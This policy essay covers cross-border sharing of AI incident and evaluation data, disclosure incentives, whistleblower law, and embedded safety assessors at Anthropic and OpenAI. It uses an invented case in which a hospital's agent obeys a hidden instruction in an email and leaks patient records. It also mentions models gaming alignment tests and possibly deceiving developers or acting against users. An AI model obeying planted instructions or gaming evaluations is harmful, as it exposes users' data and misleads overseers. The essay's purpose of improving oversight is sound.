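Some leaders at the summit wanted to use access to their markets as leverage. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that AI should be sold to a country only if that country can cut it off in an emergency. She also agreed that a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security that his government promotes, before entering a market. Barbados is too small a market to impose such terms alone. Developers would find it much harder to ignore a group of countries that agreed on the same conditions, including which reports a company must provide and who may check them.

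## How can confidential risk data be shared across borders?

To compare risks, a country needs test results for each task, details of incidents, and usage figures to convert incident counts into rates. It may not get this information even if it makes reporting a condition of market access, because companies and other governments consider much of it too sensitive to send abroad.

Evaluators and developers hold the test results, and developers have most of the usage figures. Incident details are more scattered. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on an attack against an AI agent should contain. Such a report might need the agent's memory, its tools and permissions, its messages with other agents, and a log of its steps, but the developer, the customer and the maker of a tool may each have only part of this.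 Logs can also be deleted before anyone discovers the attack. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep some of them for at least six months, but an attacker who corrupts an agent's memory gradually may go unnoticed for longer.

### Reasons for withholding data

Usage figures show competitors how well a product is selling, and logs can reveal how a company built it. Kolt and colleagues add that developers fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and don't want to take these risks unless their competitors do too. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach shows that the fear of lawsuits is realistic. A duty to disclose test results might lead some developers to test less rigorously.

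Logs also contain what users typed, and privacy laws such as the EU's restrict sending personal data abroad. Sharing can also create security risks, because attackers can use an accurate account of a successful attack to repeat it. The experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned that attackers might target the reporting systems themselves.

Governments have their own reasons to withhold risk data. A rival state that learns of a flaw in a country's AI could exploit it instead of helping to fix it, and sharing test results may reveal how far the country's industry is ahead or behind.

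An invented incident can illustrate how different ways of sharing deal with these obstacles. A Brazilian hospital uses an American company's agent to manage appointments. An attacker sends the hospital an email with a hidden instruction, which the agent follows. Because of a flaw in a connector (software that lets the agent operate the hospital's database), the attacker obtains the records of 4,000 patients. Hospitals in Japan use the same agent and connector, so Japan's health regulator needs to know about the incident. The developer's full report includes the hidden instruction, the agent's logs, the name of the connector and the number of hospitals that use it.

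### Bilateral agreements

Under bilateral agreements, the developer could send the report to an American government institute, which could share it with its Japanese counterpart, which could then send it to the health regulator. The developer might remove the usage figures as a trade secret. The American institute might withhold the hidden instruction until American hospitals had protected themselves. The Japanese institute might have promised not to pass on anything without permission, as is common when governments share secrets. The regulator could receive only a warning that "some medical agents" are vulnerable and not know which hospitals to call.

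Two governments that trust each other can share more with each other than they would with a large group. The United States and the United Kingdom agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing AI. That August, the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The US institute and its UK counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Such agreements are voluntary, and companies can stop cooperating.

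Bilateral agreements also leave out countries with little to offer in return. If Brazil had no agreement with the United States, its authorities might have to rely on what the hospital knew. Connecting 20 countries in pairs takes 190 agreements, and connecting all 193 members of the UN would take 18,528.

A foreign institute that receives American test results also needs to know what the tests were for. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined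 to produce key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit in September.

The government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". In withholding it, officials cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and privileged government documents. Protect Democracy had also asked for the names of the framework's "trusted partners", its legal basis, and the terms on which AI companies join a clearing house called GOLD EAGLE.

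Governments have good reason to hide test questions and unfixed flaws, but less reason to hide the terms on which companies take part. Allied governments may have received the framework in private, but other regulators cannot tell which models it covers or whether passing an American review means the same as passing their own.

### A central clearing house

A clearing house collects reports from many members and distributes them in a common form. In the hospital case, the developer would file one report. The clearing house would remove the names of the developer and the hospital, classify the incident, and send the same notice to every member, including Brazil and Japan, perhaps within a day. If a Japanese hospital had already reported a similar theft, the clearing house could connect the two cases.

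The notice would probably leave out the hidden instruction, because each additional member makes a leak more likely. If each of 40 members has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The clearing house might also withhold the connector's name until its maker had fixed the flaw. Japan's regulator would learn quickly that hospitals were in danger, but might have to wait for the connector's name, which it needed most.

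Notices also have to reach the right office. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which gives people a single point of contact and forwards their reports to the relevant agency. Pollution reports go to environmental officials, for example, and rail accident reports go to the rail regulator. An international clearing house could forward the hospital report to health regulators instead of leaving each country's AI institute to work out who needs it.

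AI companies already have a similar arrangement among themselves. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, testing models or preparing for incidents. The arrangement also has to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law, which limits what rival companies may tell each other.

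In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared material including collections of jailbreaks and had used it to make their models safer. It gave no figures for how many warnings members had exchanged or how quickly they had acted on them. The safety claim is plausible, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, but outsiders cannot check it.

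In the hospital case, the developer could send the hidden instruction to the Forum's five other members, who could test their own agents the same day. Neither Japan's regulator nor the hospital would receive it through this channel. Hugging Face, the main outside victim of the 2026 breach, was not a member either, so an alert within the Forum would not have reached it. The Forum plans to include other frontier developers and is exploring how to share information with governments.

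Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it from others, which gives them a reason to contribute. But if the rule were applied to governments, it would exclude countries that have no AI developers and few means of detecting incidents. A clearing house could let these countries contribute in other ways, such as translating test questions or reporting how products fail in local languages.

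The Frontier Model Forum also argues that sharing a warning with other companies should not trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, because companies would then share less. That is probably true, but the Forum's members are also the companies that would have to report. If sharing became a way to avoid reporting, six companies could know about a danger that no government had heard of. The law could avoid both problems by basing the duty to report on the event alone, so that sharing a warning would neither create nor remove that duty.

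### A common form for banks

A clearing house works best if its members describe incidents in the same way. Banks have a model for this in the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), which the Financial Stability Board published in April 2025. The Board coordinates financial authorities from the major economies. Without a shared format, an international bank hit by a cyberattack may have to report it to several authorities, each with its own form, while its staff are still trying to restore services.

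A FIRE report has four parts. The first identifies the bank, the recipient and the stage of the report. The second describes the incident, the third describes its impact, and the fourth covers its cause, how it ended and what the bank learned. The bank can send a brief initial report, then update the same record as it learns more. Some items are optional, and a machine-readable version lets authorities process the reports automatically.

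This addresses one of the Frontier Model Forum's complaints, that short deadlines can force companies to explain an incident before they have analysed it. In the hospital case, the first report could say only that an agent had sent patient records to an outsider, and an update under the same case number would name the connector. If the Japanese hospital had used the same form, software could match the two reports as soon as both named the connector.

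FIRE standardises the description of an incident, as the OECD's 29 criteria do for AI. Each authority still decides which incidents banks must report, how soon and to whom, and can adopt all or part of the format. Foreign authorities need a separate agreement to access the reports. An AI version would also need fields that reports on ordinary bank incidents do not, such as the agent's level of autonomy and the tools it used.

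### Tiered access with a public summary

Tiered access gives different readers different versions of the same report. In the hospital case, the American and Brazilian authorities could receive the full report. Institutes and health regulators in other countries where hospitals use the connector would receive the hidden instruction and technical details, but no patients' names. The public would get a summary saying that an agent in a South American hospital had disclosed medical records after reading a malicious email.

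Of the three arrangements, this one gives Japan's regulator the most useful information. The regulator would not receive the usage figures or the full logs, but it could find the connector and test whether the same attack worked in Japan. The arrangement depends on somebody knowing that Japan needs the report. If a reseller had supplied the Japanese hospitals without the developer's knowledge, Japan might receive only the public summary. The summary should therefore include a case number, state what kinds of information it omits, and explain how a regulator can ask for more.

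Kolt and colleagues suggest a similar division. Information about how a company trains its models would go only to governments, while information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, because a new safety technique can also reveal how a company makes its models more capable.

### How European aviation shares reports

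The EU has used a tiered system for aviation since 2015. Regulation 376/2014 covers "occurrences", meaning safety-related events, including near misses, that endanger people or an aircraft or could do so if not addressed. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and certain other staff must report listed types of occurrence that may pose a significant risk. They have 72 hours to tell their organisation, which then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. A voluntary channel accepts reports of other events and reports from people with no duty to report.

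If an airline in the EU identifies a safety risk in a report, it must send its national aviation authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days and, in principle, the final results within three months. The people who handle these reports keep personal details out of the national database. Countries pass their safety data to a European repository that aviation authorities throughout the EU can use. An authority in Portugal can therefore find out whether a fault in a Portuguese aircraft has also appeared in Finland.

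Manufacturers, airlines and other interested parties can also request information. They can receive details about their own equipment or operations, but usually only aggregated or anonymised data about anything else. To anonymise a report under the Regulation, handlers must remove the reporter's name and other details that could reveal a person's identity, including the name of the organisation involved. The public gets a yearly safety review based on this kind of data.

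The Regulation also protects the people who report. Employers may not punish staff because of a report, and authorities may not use reports to assign blame. Governments generally must not take action over an unintentional breach of the rules if they know about it only from a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies. Aviation and judicial authorities agree in advance how to balance the needs of the courts against the need for people to keep reporting.

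These rules suit learning better than accountability. A national authority knows which airline sent a report and can follow up on it, but passengers cannot use the yearly review to compare airlines. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries serve both purposes, because people are less willing to admit mistakes to someone who can punish them. AI regulators could reserve confidential reports for learning and use inspections or public reports to hold companies accountable.

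A voluntary reporting system that works in aviation may fail in another industry. The American aviation system, which NASA runs so that pilots need not report directly to their regulator, has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. A similar programme for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those later left. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, because they compete intensely and are reluctant to disclose technical details. They also note that unions, which help to run some of the aviation programmes, hardly exist in the AI industry. The mandatory European channel avoids part of this problem because airlines cannot opt out.

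The Regulation also relies on EU law and courts, which bind every member state. The United States, China and Brazil share no comparable laws or courts. A system for sharing AI risk data, modelled on the European aviation one, could begin with countries that already exchange sensitive data and admit others as they adopt similar protections.

### What coarser categories hide

Removing an airline's name from a report can leave plenty of candidates because Europe has many airlines. But there are only a few frontier AI developers worldwide, so details such as the date or the type of product may identify one of them. Kolt and colleagues note that even the choice of tests can reveal a company's identity. A clearing house can use broader categories, such as continent instead of country, but this may hide the pattern it wants members to see.

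Suppose 12 countries each report one incident of agents leaking records. Asia, Europe and the Americas each have two incidents at hospitals and two at banks. Five of the six hospital incidents involve the same connector, X, and the other seven incidents involve other connectors.

| What the shared record includes | Smallest group of matching reports | What a regulator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Country, sector and connector | 1 | X was involved in hospital incidents in five countries |
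| Continent and sector | 2 | Hospitals and banks had equally many incidents on every continent |
| Continent only | 4 | Every continent had four incidents |
| Connector only ("X" or "other") | 5 | X was involved in 5 of the 12 incidents |

The most detailed record shows the problem but makes each hospital easy to identify, especially if local newspapers have covered the incident. The continent-based records hide the hospitals' identities better but make the incidents look evenly spread. The last version protects the hospitals best and still points to the connector. Coarser data can still be useful if the clearing house removes the right details.

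The body holding the data may not know at first which details matter. It could keep the full records in a secure place, look for patterns there, and share only the fields needed to explain each pattern. It should also tell the affected system's maker and the maker's customers before the public, because attackers would read a public notice too.

Larger groups of reports do not always protect companies' identities. If all five reports about a connector came from the only developer that supports it, naming the connector would identify the developer. Readers can also learn more by combining several published versions of the same data than from any one version. Before each release, the clearing house would have to check what readers could infer by combining the new data with what they already had.

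### The Paris Call

In November 2026, several governments and companies promised closer cooperation in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They agreed to publish "non-sensitive" findings from their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. They did not define "sensitive", so a signatory could withhold the results that other countries most need. Policymakers also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

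Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to information sharing and early warning systems in general terms. The signatories only recognised the value of aligning how they classify incidents, of sharing timely information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadline for alerts and named no office to receive them. President Macron went further than the text when he announced that everyone had made commitments on sharing alerts about serious incidents.

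Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs

The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which could explain the extra governments but not the missing company. Unlike the Canadian text, the Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the matters on which the signatories want urgent results.

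The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. Google's and Meta's absence matters less for sharing among companies, because both belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The US government's absence is more serious. In the hospital case, the developer might have signed, but the authority best placed to receive its full report would not have promised to pass it on.

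### Does sharing among rivals require a crisis?

A pessimistic view is that the United States and China will share sensitive data only after an AI disaster harms people in both countries. Until then, each has an immediate reason to keep its failures secret, while the benefits of sharing are uncertain. A disaster would make the danger harder to dismiss and put pressure on leaders to act.

Experts from rival countries can agree on some things without a disaster to prompt them. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) and more than 100 contributors say that research on managing AI risks is often in everyone's interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. The contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. But they took part as individuals, and the document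 does not oblige their companies or governments to share anything.

The Hugging Face breach gives some support to the pessimists. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) notes that other AI companies disclosed worrying events of their own after OpenAI made the breach public. The Paris Call followed in November, but neither the United States nor China signed it. The breach prompted companies and smaller powers to act without bringing the two main rivals into a common system, which might take a much worse incident.

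A worse incident could also make sharing harder. If an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials might suspect a deliberate attack, and American officials might classify the logs that could show it was an accident. The Frontier Model Forum warns that institutions will be hard to revise if a major incident forces people to make decisions under pressure. Rivals could agree in advance on whom to call, what to include in a first notice and how to preserve logs, without revealing how their models work.

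Repeated exchanges can give rivals a reason to share even without a crisis. Suppose that each of two states gains 10 points from every warning it receives and loses 3 points for every warning it gives. If both share, each gains 7 points a round. A state that withholds its warning gains 10 points in that round, but gets nothing afterwards if the other state then stops sharing for good. If p is the chance that the exchange continues after each round, sharing is better when

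7 / (1 − p) > 10

which means that p must be above 30%. If a crisis raised the value of a warning to 30 points, p would only have to be above 10%. A crisis would therefore make cooperation easier, but a stable relationship could be enough.

This calculation assumes that each state notices when the other withholds a warning. But a state that hides an incident looks the same as one that has had none. The two could require each other to file a report every month, even when nothing has happened. A state that wanted to hide an incident would then have to lie, and would risk being caught if the victim or a whistleblower came forward.

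## What gives a company or government reason to report truthfully?

A company or state that must file a report can still lie in it. Whether it does depends on what it gains and on what readers can check. Two results from economics describe the extremes of what readers can check. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that when readers can verify claims, they treat silence as bad news, so nearly everyone discloses. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that when readers can't verify anything, reports from an interested party lose information, even if everyone knows what that party wants.

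### Silence, and claims nobody can check

Suppose five companies have tested their safeguards and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. Customers know these five scores but not which company got which, and they assume a silent company has the average score of all the silent ones. If nobody publishes, that average is 50, so the companies with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The average of the other three is then 30, so the company with 50 publishes too. That leaves an average of 20, so the company with 30 publishes as well. The last company can stay silent, but customers now know it scored 10.

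This works only if customers know that each company has a score, can check it, agree on which scores are good, and act on what they learn. Publishing must also cost little.

Outsiders rarely know which tests an AI company has run, so they can't tell a company with a bad result from one with no result. Ronald Dye worked out the consequences of this kind of doubt in 1985. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and readers think that half of all companies never ran the test. A company publishes only if its score is better than what readers would assume about a silent company. The dividing line is the score x at which the two are equal:

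x = (½ × 50 + ½ × x/100 × x/2) / (½ + ½ × x/100)

The cutoff is about 41, and every company that scored lower withholds its result. If readers thought that 90% of companies had run the test, the cutoff would fall to 24. A public register of completed tests would therefore put pressure on companies to publish their results, even if it didn't list scores.

Reports are also difficult to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or falsify. A good score on an alignment test may show only that training taught the model to game the test. Cotra works at METR, which reviews companies' claims about risk, so she is acknowledging the limits of her own field.

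The other assumptions are doubtful too. Publishing can help rivals and attackers, and readers disagree about what counts as good news. A high score on a hacking test may please a customer who wants a security tool but alarm a regulator.

In Crawford and Sobel's standard example, the reader of a report can't check any of it. Suppose the risk from a model lies anywhere from 0 to 100, and a regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the risk warrants. The company knows the risk and wants the rules to be 10 points laxer. If the regulator believed exact figures, the company would understate the risk by 10 points, so the regulator doesn't believe them. At most two messages remain credible, "below 70" and "above 70". The regulator sets the strictness at the middle of the reported range, 35 or 85. A company with a risk of exactly 70 would like a strictness of 60, halfway between the two, so it doesn't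 care which message it sends. Companies with a lower or higher risk do best by reporting the correct range. If the company wanted rules 25 or more points laxer, the regulator could learn nothing from its reports.

Anthropic's ratings of "very low" and "low" are about as coarse as these two messages, although real uncertainty could also explain the coarseness. Most AI risk reports fall between the two extremes. Outsiders can repeat a public test on a released model, but they can't easily check a company's claim that none of its staff saw a warning sign. A company's reason to be truthful about such matters depends on how likely a false claim is to be discovered and what would happen to the company if it were.

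### When does concealment pay?

For a company that cares only about money, concealment does not pay if

p(F + L) > g

where p is the chance of discovery, F is the fine, L is the other losses that follow discovery, and g is the cost that concealment avoids. L can include damages, lost customers and the cost of repairs the company still has to make. The cost g can include a delayed release and lawsuits that an honest report would provoke.

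Suppose that reporting a fault would cost a company $40 million, while concealing it carries a 10% chance of discovery and a $1 million fine if discovered. Concealment is then cheaper on average unless the other losses from discovery reach $399 million, because 0.1 × (1 + 399) = 40. Without the fine, the threshold would be $400 million, so the fine makes almost no difference.

| What changes | Chance of discovery | Cost avoided | Other losses must exceed |
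|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $40 million | $399 million |
| Audits make discovery more likely | 30% | $40 million | $132 million |
| 20 employees know, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it | 40% | $40 million | $99 million |
| A regulator waives a $15 million penalty for prompt reporters | 10% | $25 million | $249 million |
| All three | 53% | $25 million | $46 million |

Whistleblowers make a large difference in this example because each person who knows is a possible source. A company can respond by telling fewer people. If only five employees knew, the chance of discovery would be about 19%, even though each was just as willing to speak. This secrecy has a drawback, because engineers can't fix a fault they don't know about.

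Leniency encourages honesty by reducing the penalty for companies that report their own faults. In the table, $15 million of the $40 million is a penalty for the fault itself, which the regulator drops if the company reports promptly. The offer has to expire once the authorities learn of the fault, or the company could wait to see whether anyone finds it. Competition authorities use this method against cartels by granting immunity to the first member that confesses, which gives each member a reason to hurry. An AI developer may have no fellow conspirators, but a victim, an evaluator or one of its own employees could report the fault first.

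The condition treats a company as one careful decision-maker. A manager whose bonus depends on next month's release may give little weight to a lawsuit three years away. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so the threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters.

### The penalties and protections that exist

California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Violations include failing to report an incident, breaking the company's own safety framework, and making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The law exempts false or misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption protects honest mistakes, but it can also protect a company that avoided learning the truth.

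The maximum fine in Europe is much higher. The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, including for giving the Commission misleading information. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine would be $60 million, enough to make concealment unprofitable in the example even without other losses. If the company expected to be fined only a tenth of the maximum, the other losses would have to exceed $340 million to make concealment unprofitable.

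| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for general-purpose models |
| Whom the law protects | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and contractors | Employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants |
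| Where they can report | The attorney general, federal authorities, and colleagues with authority over them or over the problem | A supervisor or public body | Their organisation or an authority, and in some cases the public |
| Enforcement | A lawsuit against OpenAI over its safeguards | The RAISE Act starts in January 2027 | Requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic |

In the EU, fines for failing to report incidents with high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the underlying requirements have been postponed to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another.

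SB 53's whistleblower clause is narrow. It protects a safety researcher who warns the attorney general about a catastrophic risk, but not a sales engineer who gives the same warning or a researcher who goes to a newspaper. California's general labour law fills part of the gap by protecting employees who report lawbreaking to the authorities. SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern.

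New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause of its own, so employees there rely on the state's labour law. The EU's protections cover the most people and require an employer to prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. But many of the people who know most about frontier models work in San Francisco, where a European court can do little for them. None of these laws provides for paying whistleblowers, whereas the American securities regulator offers them 10–30% of what it collects in large cases.

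Companies also make their own promises. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* covers AI safety concerns as well as misconduct and forbids retaliation against anyone who speaks up in good faith. This may encourage people to report a problem early, when it is easier to fix. But the company wrote the policy and runs the process, so an employee who distrusts management still needs another way to report concerns.

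Several reporting channels can catch more incidents than a single channel. According to a study that Wei and Heim cite, American air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the aviation authority's database of wildlife collisions and added information to another 7% that had also come from other sources. The authority runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. An AI regulator could similarly accept reports from developers' employees, contractors, business customers and outside testers. A company would then find it harder to be sure that nobody else would report a fault.

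### Assessors inside the companies

Audits deter concealment only if auditors can see what a company might hide. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access to their internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic had also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

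Anthropic gives METR access on unusually open terms, which the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes in detail. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. It has also given up the right to block publication of METR's assessments.

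In November, OpenAI announced its arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of the two assessors at OpenAI that have described their terms most fully.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
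| What they see | Internal tools much like those of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can remove | Material in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; results on internal-only models are barred |
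| What the assessor can say about limits | Whether it considers a redaction justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The companies chose the assessors in every case. OpenAI also has to approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could use the same power to keep out a critic.

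Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR also takes no compensation for its assessments. METR relies mainly on donations and refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it studies.

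An assessor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR acknowledged in its report on the February–March pilot that its need for good relations with companies had influenced its process, including how it challenged redactions. METR also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

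The last objection is the most serious. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, as Anthropic can. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it is weaker, because METR has reported a finding that an assessor who only wanted to please the company would have left out. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

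For the November review, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it has under the October terms. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Readers therefore knew that something was missing but had to trust METR about how much it mattered.

The British Parliament soon ran into this limit. METR had also published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the chair of the House of Commons business and science committee asked the company about the redactions in it. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the omitted information, which might help other developers go faster. White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", but confirmed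 that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's findings, including that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. The committee could question the company, which is part of what Bovens means by accountability, but it could not check the answers. One way round this would be to let a few security-cleared advisers read the full report under supervision.

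Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. It also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Employees "help you find your blind spots", she says. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

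These limits may restrict what the pilot can find. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. That would be disappointing, but readers would still learn something from a published explanation of why Apollo couldn't answer the question. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to give such explanations as essential to the agreement.

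Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish those results. If the most worrying behaviour appeared in that model, the public report would leave it out. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can question the company's managers, but it is part of the organisation being assessed.

The other two assessors have narrower tasks. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for success) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

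*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. A short delay is sensible if publication would help an attacker. Software-security researchers often allow 90 days and then publish whether or not the company has fixed the flaw. Without such a limit, a company could hold back bad news until after a product launch.

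There is experimental evidence that the way assessors are appointed and paid affects how truthfully they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often falsely reported emissions just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a trial in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose readings were sometimes checked by a second team. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories went on to pollute less. Judging whether an AI model might deceive its developer is much harder than measuring smoke, and only a few organisations can do it, but a regulator could still assign qualified assessors in rotation and pay them from a levy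 on developers.

### Governments that promote the firms they report on

A ministry faces no fine for an evasive report, and ministers who hope to attract AI companies or buy their products have reasons to want good news. In June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Britain's AISI belongs to a ministry whose tasks include attracting technology firms, and the British government has signed partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

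The simplest remedy is to separate promotion from oversight. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974 and created a separate safety regulator. A government that keeps its AI institute within a ministry can still limit what ministers can influence.

A fixed mandate sets out in law which subjects an institute must report on. The UK's AISI has no such mandate. In February 2025 ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They may have been right to concentrate on the gravest dangers, but they could drop a subject without a vote in Parliament. A law could require the institute to cover a few subjects and leave it free to add others, since a detailed list would soon be out of date.

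A protected budget makes it harder for a government to punish an agency for an unwelcome finding. Britain's National Audit Office, which examines government spending, submits its budget to a commission of members of Parliament instead of to the Treasury. An AI institute could do the same and have its funding set for several years. Funding also affects whether outside reviewers are independent. AISI helps fund METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance, so neither could present METR as a fully independent judge of its work.

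Fixed publication dates make use of Grossman and Milgrom's result. Readers can infer little from a missing report if an institute may publish whenever it likes, but they will suspect bad news if it has promised a report on the first Tuesday of March and none appears. Statistical offices announce their release dates in advance for this reason, and many also restrict how early ministers can see the figures. The institute could be allowed to withhold a dangerous detail, but it would still publish the rest on time and say that it had withheld something.

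Appointment rules can protect officials who report unwelcome findings. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. The head of the UK National Audit Office can be removed early only if both Houses of Parliament agree, and serves a single ten-year term, so has no reason to seek favour in the hope of reappointment. Barring officials who report on AI risk from moving straight to an AI company would remove another incentive to report favourably, although it might deter some of the few people with the right skills.

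These rules protect an institute from ministers but not from companies. AISI tests unreleased models because developers let it, and Anthropic has already declined to submit some. An institute that fears losing access has a reason to soften its reports even if its budget is safe, so it also needs a legal right to test the models it reports on. The European Commission has a form of this right, since it can fine a company that refuses access for an evaluation.

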